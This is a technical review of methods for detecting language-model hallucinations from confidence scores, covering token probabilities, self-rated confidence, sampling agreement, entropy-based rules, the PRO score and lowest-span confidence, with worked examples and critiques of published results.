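# Aggregating candidate confidence scores to detect hallucinations in language models

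## Candidate answers and their confidence scores

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. This procedure does not check the text against the facts, so a model that did not learn the right answer in training will usually still produce a fluent answer. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. Hallucination detection means trying to flag these answers automatically, before anyone relies on them.

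Some hallucination detectors use only the model's own output: the probabilities of its tokens, its other answers to the same question, or its rating of an answer. Each of these yields a confidence score, which should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A single question can yield dozens of scores, and a detector has to combine them into one before it can raise a warning.

### What counts as a hallucination, and why confidence bears on it

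The experiments use "hallucination" more broadly than everyday speech, where the word suggests invention. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, count any error a model makes as a hallucination, and they cite a survey that found 31 frameworks for defining the term. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, count any nonfactual content. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use the term for an incorrect answer and study mainly short factual questions.

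Researchers count wrong answers as hallucinations because a program can check an answer against a reference answer, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model made something up or repeated a mistake from its training data. As a result, flaws in the answer key can cause correct answers to be labelled hallucinations. Seo and colleagues give the example of a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. The key lists only physics, so "mathematics", which is also true, counts as wrong.

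Low confidence can signal an error because a model spreads probability across many continuations when its training text rarely or never stated the fact. Any plausible year or surname then fits about equally well, so each gets a small share and repeated runs give different answers. If the training text stated the fact many times, one continuation gets most of the probability and repeated runs give the same answer.

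Correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores, but there are exceptions in both directions. A false answer can score high because a model can repeat a common falsehood very consistently. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence whose words fit together well. Orgad and colleagues distinguish errors that a model repeats consistently from errors that appear occasionally among many others, and only the second kind shows up as a spread of answers. A correct answer can also score low because the model may have several ways to phrase it, which divides the probability among them. Some methods therefore group answers by meaning before counting them.

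### Two meanings of "candidate"

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" At the first position of the answer, the model might assign a probability of 0.62 to "Can", 0.21 to "Syd", 0.08 to "The" and less to every other token. These are candidate tokens, the alternatives for a single position. The model computes their probabilities anyway, so they require no extra computation. Another option is to ask the model the question five times and collect "Canberra", "Canberra", "Sydney", "Canberra" and "It is Canberra". These are candidate answers. Each one requires a full generation, but a reader could judge it true or false.

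Research on pooling the top scores uses both candidate tokens and complete candidate answers, often describing them in the same words. Seo and colleagues average the highest probabilities among the candidate tokens at the first position. Xiong and colleagues, and Bouchard and Chauhan, compare complete answers. Token probabilities at one position sum to 1, so the mean of the top five cannot exceed 0.2, while the mean score of five complete answers can be anywhere up to 1. A threshold from one kind of study therefore cannot be used for the other.

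### AUROC, the usual yardstick

Most comparisons of confidence scores use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, there are six such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

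The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.83 if every score in the example were ten times smaller. It therefore can't be used to choose the threshold for flagging an answer, or to check whether answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The latter is calibration, which has its own measures. A coarse scale can lower the AUROC, because a score that takes only a few values produces many ties.

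### Scores from token probabilities

The most direct score for a complete answer is its sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L$$

Every factor is at most 1, so longer answers score lower whatever their content. The usual correction takes the *L*-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

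$$P_{\text{norm}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L)^{1/L}$$

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) traces this length-normalised form to two earlier groups that had both noticed the bias against long answers.

With invented figures, the effect looks like this. The last column is a third option, the lowest token probability in the answer.

| Answer | Product | Length-normalised | Lowest token |
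|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, each 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 tokens, each 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 tokens: one at 0.2, two at 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 12 tokens: one at 0.2, eleven at 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

In the first two rows, the model's confidence in each token is the same for both answers, but the product makes the longer one look much less reliable. Normalisation corrects this, but it can also hide a single doubtful token in a long answer. In the last two rows, one such token, perhaps a name or date that determines whether the answer is correct, lowers the short answer's normalised score to 0.58 but leaves the long one's at 0.87, close to the scores of answers with no doubtful token. The lowest-token score detects the doubtful token in both answers, but it also falls when the model is only uncertain about wording.

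Which of these scores works best depends on the data. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the length-normalised probability and the lowest token probability on answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest token probability did very well on NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

The score also depends on which tokens are included. Orgad and colleagues let models answer freely and then isolated the "exact answer tokens", the ones that determine whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a small open model, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the lowest token score had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the exact answer tokens alone. On a set of mathematics questions, the gain was larger, from 0.51 to 0.71. Using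 only the exact answer tokens does not always help, however. On Winobias, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns, it lowered the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.53.

Token probabilities also have biases unrelated to length. Yaldiz and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-chat gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, although it was similarly accurate on both. The same score can therefore correspond to a different likelihood of being correct for a "when" question than for a "who" question.

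### Scores from the model's own rating

A model can also state its confidence in words if the prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This needs no access to token probabilities, and the stated probability refers to the claim rather than to its phrasing. But when Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, the stated values fell mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, while actual accuracy was much lower. Those models are now old, and the size of the error may well differ in current ones. The bunching is a separate problem, because a score with four or five distinct values cannot rank answers finely.

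Xiong and colleagues tried several prompts to reduce overconfidence. One asks the model to reason before answering. Another asks for the rating in a separate chat session, on the theory that errors are easier to spot in someone else's work. A third asks for several best guesses, each with a probability, so that the model must divide its confidence among them. A fourth has the model rate each step of its reasoning and multiplies the ratings, which reintroduces the length effect, since ten steps at 95% each come to 60%. Suitable prompts reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard. Methods that use token probabilities did modestly better than the text-only methods, for example 0.605 against 0.522 in AUROC, though neither figure is far from guessing.

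A related method is the yes/no self-check. The prompt shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true, and the score is the probability the model gives to the token "True". Orgad and colleagues, who take the method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), call it P(True). Its performance varies widely between models. On TriviaQA, Yaldiz and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.842 for P(True) with Llama3-8b, compared with 0.748 for length-normalised probability. With Gemma-7b, P(True) scored 0.517, barely above chance, while length-normalised probability scored 0.628.

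When an interface returns only text, the self-check score has to come from the reply itself. Bouchard and Chauhan asked for "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure" and scored these replies 1, 0 and 0.5. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, this score reached an AUROC of 0.51 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 0.88 for their best score based on agreement among sampled answers. Because the self-check score has only three possible values, many pairs of correct and incorrect answers must have received the same score.

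### Collecting the candidate answers

Measuring agreement requires several answers, which can come from random sampling or beam search. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so more probable answers tend to come up more often. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers at every position, say five, and extends each of them. It is good at finding high-probability text, but the five results are always different strings, often differing by only an article or a comma, so counting repeats gives no information. Beam search can work for a rule that uses the probabilities of the few most likely answers, but a rule that counts agreement needs random sampling, which Xiong and colleagues and Bouchard and Chauhan used. Xiong and colleagues also paraphrased the question or added a misleading hint to see whether the answer stayed the same.

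Temperature controls how widely the samples spread. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, every run returns the same answer, so agreement is perfect whether the answer is right or wrong. At a very high temperature, the model garbles even well-established facts. A useful setting lies between these extremes, and a threshold chosen at one temperature should not be used at another.

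Bouchard and Chauhan generated 15 candidate answers per question, in addition to the original answer, for 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. They chose a large number to make their comparisons robust, and say that fewer will do in practice. Each further sample should add less information than the one before. If a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time, the share measured from 5 independent samples has a standard error of about 0.22. The error falls to 0.13 with 15 samples and 0.09 with 30.

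*UQLM* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for such scores, notes that methods based on repeated sampling work with any model but add delay and generation cost. The toolkit's documentation, CVS Health's *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, gives five sampled responses as the default. With five, an exact-match agreement score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. That may be enough to roughly flag suspect answers, but it is rather coarse for ranking thousands of them.

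Duplicate answers must be either kept or merged before their scores are pooled. Rules that count agreement need the duplicates, because repetition is the evidence they use. For rules that average the highest sequence probabilities, either choice can be defended, but the results differ. Suppose three of five samples read "Canberra", with a probability of 0.70 each, and the other two are "Sydney" at 0.12 and "Melbourne" at 0.05. The mean of the top three is 0.70 if the duplicates stay, which describes only the favourite answer, and 0.29 if each distinct answer counts once, which describes the three best alternatives together. A threshold tuned on one of these means will misclassify answers if it is applied to the other. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that exact string comparison also misses duplicates that differ only in wording, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" count as a disagreement.

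### Reading only the first token

Seo and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. It generates no extra answers and uses only the candidate tokens for the first position of the answer, because the model's confidence in later tokens depends on the tokens before them. In their example, a model asked for an explanation about Obama wrongly answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The probabilities are close to zero up to "Harry Potter" because the words conflict with the question. They rise almost to the maximum from "Philosopher" on because the preceding words strongly support the rest of the title. The model is by then completing a familiar title, so the high probabilities are not evidence that the answer about Obama is correct.

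Averaging confidence over the whole answer hides the low-confidence tokens that may signal a hallucination. In a made-up example, two tokens at 0.02 and six at 0.98 have an arithmetic mean of 0.74, which seems fairly high. A longer name adds more high-confidence tokens and raises the mean further. Seo and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested LLaMA-3-8B on Mintaka, a set of factual questions. Mean confidence correlated less strongly with correctness as they averaged over more tokens.

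The first token is informative only if the answer starts there. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" starts with "The", and a high probability for "The" reflects grammar. Seo and colleagues therefore add "You must answer in only one word" to the question. When asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the Twilight series, the model tends to begin by repeating the title under a normal prompt. The title gets a high probability whether or not the model has any information about the book. Under the one-word prompt, the leading candidate was "Tw", the beginning of "Twilight", which does depend on such information. The added instruction raised AUROC in most of their tests of scores based on first-token confidence alone.

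It is unclear how common the repetition is under each prompt, because the paper's text and table conflict. Seo and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 2,152 requests for an explanation and counted how often the most probable first token repeated part of the subject's name. The share was 84.5% under one prompt and 12.1% under the other, so the prompt changes the first token drastically. The text assigns the 84.5% to the normal prompt, but the table lists it under the one-word prompt. The counts for answers that begin with "the" are swapped in the same way. The table's column headings are probably reversed, since the text fits both the argument and the *Breaking Dawn* example, but confirming this would require a new count.

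The method has limits. Two different answers can share a first token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do, in which case the method merges their probabilities. Many questions have no one-word answer. Showing users a full sentence requires a second call to get the one-word reply, and the score applies to that reply, not to the sentence. Seo and colleagues advise great caution with long answers.

### What commercial interfaces return

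Scores based on token probabilities require access to those probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware has it. Access through a commercial interface depends on the product, and OpenAI's interface has become restrictive for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, parameter support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. The details come mostly from developers who tested the interface and posted their results on the company's forum.

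In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message returned when token probabilities are requested from a reasoning model, and describes the refusal as more or less expected across the GPT-5 series, although the same developer did get some from GPT-5.1. According to a January 2026 thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned token probabilities for plain text, provided that the reasoning effort was set to "none". When the request also specified a fixed data format for the output, GPT-5.1 returned an empty list, whereas GPT-4.1 filled it. This is inconvenient because a fixed format with a field for the answer would be the easiest way to locate the exact answer tokens.

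Control over sampling follows a similar pattern. One developer in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set GPT-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 and learned from the error message that the model accepts only the default of 1. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". A later post, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports the same for more models and adds that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request omits the reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 does not. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, a third-party summary from March 2026 that rates its own reliability as medium, also lists temperature as unsupported by reasoning models, including GPT-5.

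These reports come from users, cover only one company and stop at GPT-5.5. The rules have changed between consecutive versions, so a developer should send a test request to the exact model and settings before relying on token probabilities. Turning off reasoning to get them may also change the answers being checked.

Sampling still works under these restrictions. A model with its temperature fixed at 1 still produces varied answers, and a program can send the same question five times as separate requests. Scores that compare the resulting texts don't need token probabilities. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) notes that this is true of all the sampling-based scores it tests. These scores are the safest starting point for a closed reasoning model, though they require several generations for every question.

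## Fixed rules that pool the highest confidence scores

When an interface returns token probabilities, the simplest way to combine them is to put the few highest into a short formula. The formula has only one or two constants, but choosing them well usually requires some labelled answers, so these rules are not entirely training-free.

### The top-n mean

Seo and colleagues use a plain average as the confidence-only method in their experiments. The rule sorts the candidate tokens for the first position of the answer by probability, from *s*₁ downwards, and averages the *n* highest. It predicts a correct answer if

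$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \ge t$$

and a hallucination otherwise.

A grid search sets both constants. It tries every pair of *n* and *t* on training questions with graded answers, and the pair with the highest accuracy is then used on the test questions. The Mintaka training set has 7,583 questions. Of the two constants, only *n* affects the AUROC figures, because *t* is a threshold and AUROC is computed across all thresholds.

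The paper describes the grid twice, and the descriptions conflict. In one, *n* runs from 1 to 30 and *t* from 0 to 0.1 in 3,000 steps, which makes 90,000 pairs. In the other, *t* has 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and *n* has 3,000 values between 1 and 30. The second description cannot be right as written, because *n* counts tokens and can take only 30 values in that range.

The range of *t* affects any repeat of the search, because the mean of the top *n* probabilities cannot exceed 1/*n*. At *n* = 15 the limit is 0.067, and a grid of 1,000 thresholds from 0 to 1 has only about 67 below it, compared with about 2,000 for the finer grid. The finer grid works poorly at *n* = 1 because it stops at 0.1, and the leading token's probability will usually be above that even when the model is unsure. The search would then accept nearly every answer at *n* = 1 and would tend to prefer a larger *n*.

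When Seo and colleagues varied *n* for LLaMA-3-8B on Mintaka, the correlation between the mean of the *n* highest scores and correctness peaked near *n* = 15. They attribute this to the extra information that more candidates give about where the model's output vector lies among the tokens of its vocabulary. A simpler reading is that the rule measures how much probability lies outside the fifteen leading tokens, because ranking questions by the mean is the same as ranking them by the sum when *n* is fixed. If a lot of probability lies outside, the model has not narrowed its choice to even fifteen tokens.

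The peak at 15 comes from one model and one question set, so 15 is only a starting point for a search. Using it also requires an interface that returns at least fifteen candidates. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the median probability of the tenth candidate was already below 0.0001, but that figure covers every token of an answer, and most tokens are easy to predict. Lower-ranked candidates probably have more probability at the first token of a factual answer.

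With the one-word instruction and the 8B model, the top-*n* mean reached an AUROC of 0.72 on Mintaka, 0.78 on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), 0.69 on ParaRel (simple facts in fixed templates) and 0.63 on Explain (requests to describe a subject). With the normal prompt, the AUROCs were 0.65, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.49 respectively. With the one-word instruction and a 70B model, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.74 on the three sets of short questions and 0.57 on Explain. These results are decent for a rule that uses a single position, but the rule is hardly usable for long explanations.

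### What the mean hides

The mean depends only on the total probability of the top *n* candidates, so it cannot tell a clear favourite from a tie. The table compares it with three other rules on two invented cases. The gap is the difference between the first and second probabilities. The entropy is computed after rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1, with natural logarithms:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i$$

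| Top three probabilities | Mean | Maximum | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 1.10 |

In the first case the model strongly favors one token, and in the second it gives three tokens roughly equal probability. The mean is 0.32 in both. The other three rules separate the cases easily (a high entropy means low confidence). Raising *n* to 15 doesn't fix this, because the mean still ignores how the probability is divided among the fifteen. The mean probably works on real questions because a model that splits probability more evenly among its leading candidates also tends to leave more for the rest.

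Each alternative misses some differences between distributions. The maximum ignores the second-highest score, so it is 0.50 whether the second token scores 0.45 or 0.05. The gap between the top two scores separates those cases but ignores all lower scores. With scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the gap is 0.10, and it stays at 0.10 if thirty tokens at 0.01 each replace the third. That change raises entropy from 1.09 to 2.11.

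Rescaling the scores hides from entropy how much probability lies outside the candidate list, a weakness the mean doesn't have. Three candidates at 0.32 each and three at 0.03 each both rescale to a third each, so both sets have the maximum entropy of 1.10. But in the second set 91% of the probability lies outside the list, and the mean is 0.03 instead of 0.32. A long candidate list reduces this problem because it leaves less probability out.

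*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses such a list. The method runs a single greedy decode, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then computes the entropy of the 100 leading candidates at that position and turns it into a confidence score:

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad K = 100$$

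The score is 0 if all the candidates are equally probable and 1 if a single token has all the probability. Its scale depends on *K*. A three-way tie scores 0 with *K* = 3, but it scores 0.76 with *K* = 100 and negligible probability among the other 97 candidates, since log 100 is about four times log 3. A threshold therefore applies only to the value of *K* it was chosen for.

Entropy can also be pooled over several complete answers. The TopK score in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) averages the rescaled entropy over all the tokens of an answer, averages the results over the answers and adds the variance between answers of their mean log-probability:

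$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \text{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i)$$

Here *H*ᵢ is the mean entropy of answer *i* and ℓ̄ᵢ is the mean log-probability of its tokens. The second term, the variance, rises when the model assigns high probability to the tokens of some answers and low probability to those of others. If an interface returns only the chosen token, every entropy is zero and only the variance remains in the score. The formula gives the two terms equal weight although one is in units of log-probability and the other is in those units squared, so their balance is arbitrary.

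### Pooling the most probable answers

Different tokens can begin the same answer. A correct reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" can start with "The" or "Canberra", but a rule that pools scores at a single token position treats these as different answers. Pooling the probabilities of complete answers avoids some of this problem, though it still counts "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" separately.

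Entropy is again the natural measure, now over complete answers, but it cannot be computed exactly because the sum runs over every text the model could produce. The sum comes from the logarithmic score, the scoring rule from which entropy is derived. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) instead derives its measure from the zero-one score, which involves only the most probable answer. The uncertainty then reduces to −log *p*₁, where *p*₁ is that answer's probability. The paper's estimate, G-NLL, uses the answer from one greedy decode.

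Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.275, but the best answer starting with B has probability 0.405. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), the greedy estimate still performs very well in practice.

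Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that a single answer is too few, because it ignores other plausible answers, especially when the question is ambiguous. Their score, PRO (for "probability only"), uses the *K* most probable answers, with probabilities *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ … ≥ *p*_K:

$$\text{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

A high value means the model is uncertain. When *K* = 1, the sum vanishes and leaves −log *p*₁, so the score based on only the most probable answer is a special case.

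PRO is a lower bound on the entropy. To prove it, split the entropy after the *K*-th answer. Every later answer has a probability of at most *p*_K, so its −log *p*ᵢ is at least −log *p*_K, and the later answers together have whatever probability the first *K* leave over:

$$H \;\ge\; -\sum_{i \le K} p_i \log p_i \;-\; \log p_K \Big(1 - \sum_{i \le K} p_i\Big)$$

$$\phantom{H} \;=\; -\log p_K - \sum_{i \le K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K} \;=\; \text{PRO}$$

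PRO in effect treats the missing probability as if it were divided among candidates that each have probability *p*_K. If those candidates are actually less likely than that, the true entropy is higher. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a high PRO score therefore guarantees high entropy. Entropy can still be high when the score is low.

The proof requires every omitted answer to be no more probable than *p*_K. Sorting guarantees this for answers the program generated and then dropped, but not for answers it never generated. Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the search misses the second. With *K* = 2, PRO uses 0.50 and 0.05 to get 1.84, more than twice the true entropy of 0.86. Beam search is less likely than random sampling to miss such an answer, but it still can.

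With *K* = 3 and answers at probabilities 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, the first term of the PRO score is −log 0.05, or 2.996. Subtracting 0.70 × log 14 and 0.10 × log 2 leaves about 1.08. For answers at 0.22, 0.18 and 0.15, the score is 1.897 − 0.084 − 0.033, or about 1.78. The flatter list gets the higher uncertainty, as it should. But the negative log probability of the top answer alone separates the two lists more widely, at 0.36 and 1.51. PRO gives the confident model a score above 0.36 because it treats the 0.15 of probability outside the top three as three more answers at 0.05.

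Each further answer raises PRO or leaves it unchanged, provided that the probabilities sum to at most 1, so a larger *K* brings PRO closer to the true entropy. A larger *K* may not make PRO a better detector, though, because the answers in the tail may just add noise.

### The cutoff

Nguyen and colleagues let *K* vary from question to question to exclude improbable answers. The program generates *N* answers and keeps those with a probability of at least α. It keeps all of them when α = 0 and only the top one when α = *p*₁.

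For example, with α = 0.15, only the 0.70 answer remains in the confident model's list above, while all three answers remain in the hesitant model's list.

| Answer probabilities | Top answer only | PRO, *K* = 3 | PRO, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.22, 0.18, 0.15 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Difference | 1.16 | 0.70 | 1.42 |

The cutoff leaves the confident score low and raises the uncertain one. A wider gap between the scores does not by itself improve AUROC, but it allows a larger margin before other questions with mixed lists swap order in the ranking. The benefit depends on the cutoff α. The probabilities of distinct answers sum to at most 1, so α = 0.4 keeps at most two answers, and any cutoff above 0.5 keeps at most one.

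It is unclear what the method does when no answer reaches α, since the list is then empty, there is no *p*_K, and the formula is undefined. Nguyen and colleagues define α as no larger than *p*₁, which rules this case out, but it will arise in practice because they set one α for a whole question set. The extended version of the paper, *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025), lists ten answers from Gemma-7B, an open Google model, to each of three questions. For two of the questions, the top answers have probabilities of only 0.144 and 0.147, well below the recommended default α of 0.4.

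If no answer reaches the threshold α, the obvious fix would be to use the single most probable answer. The code is on GitHub under the account manhitv (2026), also with the title *Probabilities Are All You Need*. Its README gives the command for computing the score but no rule for this case, and the published results give mixed evidence on whether the code uses this fallback. For Falcon-40B on SciQ, a set of science questions, α was 0.90 and PRO had the same AUROC as the top answer alone, 0.674, which fits the fallback. For Gemma-7B on the same questions, α was 0.50, which at most one distinct answer can reach unless two tie exactly. The fallback would again make the two scores identical, yet PRO had an AUROC of 0.787 and the top answer 0.755. So either the code treats an empty list differently, or the probabilities it uses can add up to more than 1. Anyone reproducing the figures should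 check how the script `pro.py` handles this case, and anyone writing their own version has to choose a fallback.

Some examples in the extended version have probabilities that add up to more than 1. When Gemma-7B was asked for the sixth US president, its ten candidates included "John Quincy Adams" three times, each at 0.455, and the ten probabilities sum to about 1.74. The duplicates may come from the diverse beam search used in the experiments, which searches in separate groups, since plain beam search returns distinct strings.

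The copies change the score substantially. With α = 0.1, the published PRO score for this question is 0.404, but counting each answer once gives 1.36. The published score is also lower than the 0.788 for the top answer alone, which could not happen if all the answers were distinct. The answer is correct, so the copies moved the score in the right direction, and some of PRO's advantage may come from rewarding repetition. Repetition is a form of agreement, which the formula is not supposed to measure.

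### How well PRO performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested PRO on five older open models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Llama2-13B, Falcon-11B and Falcon-40B) and three question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions). They generated ten answers per question. A model's most probable answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3.

PRO had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Its mean AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the single most probable answer, 0.709 for the best meaning-based method, and 0.600 for entropy estimated directly from the ten answers. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning first, had a mean of 0.618. The authors computed it from the beam-search answers, and it might have scored higher with random samples.

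About two thirds of PRO's total gain over using only the most probable answer comes from two of the 15 settings, Llama2-13B on TriviaQA and on SciQ. The top answer alone did badly there, and PRO raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.802 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.716 on SciQ, though it was not the best method in either setting. The average gain over the other 13 settings is about 0.009. Two of the 11 wins, both with Falcon-40B, are ties with the top answer alone.

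The size of PRO's lead also depends on the correctness threshold used to grade answers. For Gemma-7B on SciQ, PRO came first at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.5, but its margin over the single most probable answer fell from 0.032 at the standard 0.3 to 0.009 at 0.5.

They also compared the adaptive cutoff with a fixed *K* on TriviaQA. The figures are AUROCs.

| Answers pooled | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama2-13B |
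|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.684 |
| *K* = 2 | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.795 |
| *K* = 3 | 0.795 | 0.831 | 0.801 |
| *K* = 4 | 0.783 | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| *K* = 5 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| *K* = 6 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.799 |
| *K* = 7 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.802 |
| *K* = 8 | 0.780 | 0.827 | 0.809 |
| *K* = 9 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| *K* = 10 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.806 |
| PRO with tuned α | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

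The best fixed *K* is 1 for Gemma-2B, 2 for Gemma-7B and 8 for Llama2-13B, so pooling more answers does not reliably help, although it tightens the bound on the entropy. The adaptive cutoff beats every fixed *K* for the two Gemma models but loses to three fixed values for Llama2-13B. Averaged over the three models, *K* = 2 scores 0.811, against 0.767 for *K* = 1 and 0.821 for PRO, so it achieves about four fifths of PRO's gain over *K* = 1 with nothing to tune. The comparison slightly favors *K* = 2, because choosing it after seeing this table uses the test results.

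The tuning is the main reason to be careful with the headline result. Nguyen and colleagues call PRO "training-free", and they fit no weights, but they chose α for every combination of model and question set by grid search on about 100 labelled examples each time, roughly 1,500 in all. The chosen values run from 0.05 for Gemma-7B on Natural Questions to 0.90 for Falcon-40B on SciQ. For Gemma-7B alone they are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.05 on the three sets, so a value tuned on one kind of question may be quite wrong for another. The closest competitor, which uses only the single most probable answer, needed no labels.

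A hundred examples is also a small sample for choosing α. An AUROC of 0.75 measured on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.05, twice PRO's average gain. Comparing values of α on the same examples cancels part of that noise, but the choice will still depend partly on luck. When no labelled data is available, the authors recommend α = 0.4, which they say might perform robustly. The mean of 0.739 comes from tuned values of α, so it shows little about how well the default would perform.

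PRO also takes more computation than the top-*n* mean, since it needs ten generations as well as token probabilities. On this evidence, someone with token probabilities but no labels should start with the single most probable answer, or with a fixed *K* of 2 if several answers are already available. PRO with a tuned cutoff is worth trying once labels are available for the actual questions.

### Pooling the lowest scores within one answer

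Rules that pool the highest scores apply to candidate tokens or candidate answers, which are alternatives to one another. The highest scores show whether the model has a favourite, while the lowest are uninformative because they are close to zero for every question. Other rules pool the lowest scores, but they apply to the tokens within a single answer, which all occur together. The highest probabilities in an answer mostly belong to tokens that follow from grammar or complete familiar names, and the lowest mark the places where the model was least sure.

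The lowest token probability is the simplest such rule, but a rare surname or an odd split of a word into tokens can pull it down in a correct answer. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, smooth it over neighbouring words. Their method first joins the tokens back into words and gives each word the mean probability of its tokens. It then averages each pair of adjacent words and takes the lowest of these averages as the confidence of the whole answer:

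$$C = \min_{k} \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

where *q*_k is the confidence of word *k*. The risk score is −log *C*, and a one-word answer uses its only word. Suppose an answer has word confidences of 0.95, 0.97, 0.30, 0.96 and 0.98. Its lowest pair averages 0.63. If the fourth word is also doubtful, at 0.25, the lowest pair falls to 0.275. The lowest single word barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.25. The rule thus tolerates one surprising word but reacts strongly to two in a row.

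The method needs a single answer and its token probabilities, without labels or a list of candidates. Qiao and colleagues tested it on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. When they judged correctness by how similar an answer's meaning was to a reference answer, the method's mean AUROC over these 16 settings was 0.799. This was 0.047 higher than the mean for the lowest token probability and 0.178 higher than the mean for perplexity, which averages over the whole answer.

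About three fifths of the large gain over perplexity comes from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD and CoQA, where the model answers from a given text. Perplexity scored between 0.30 and 0.39 there, well below chance, which means that wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence scores than right ones. The gain over the lowest token probability is smaller and also varies. On Natural Questions, the lowest token probability did better than the new method for both models, for example 0.797 against 0.773 with Qwen2.5-7B. Qiao and colleagues compared these two methods 32 times, using two ways of judging correctness. The new method's advantage remained statistically significant in 19 of those comparisons after correction for the number of tests.

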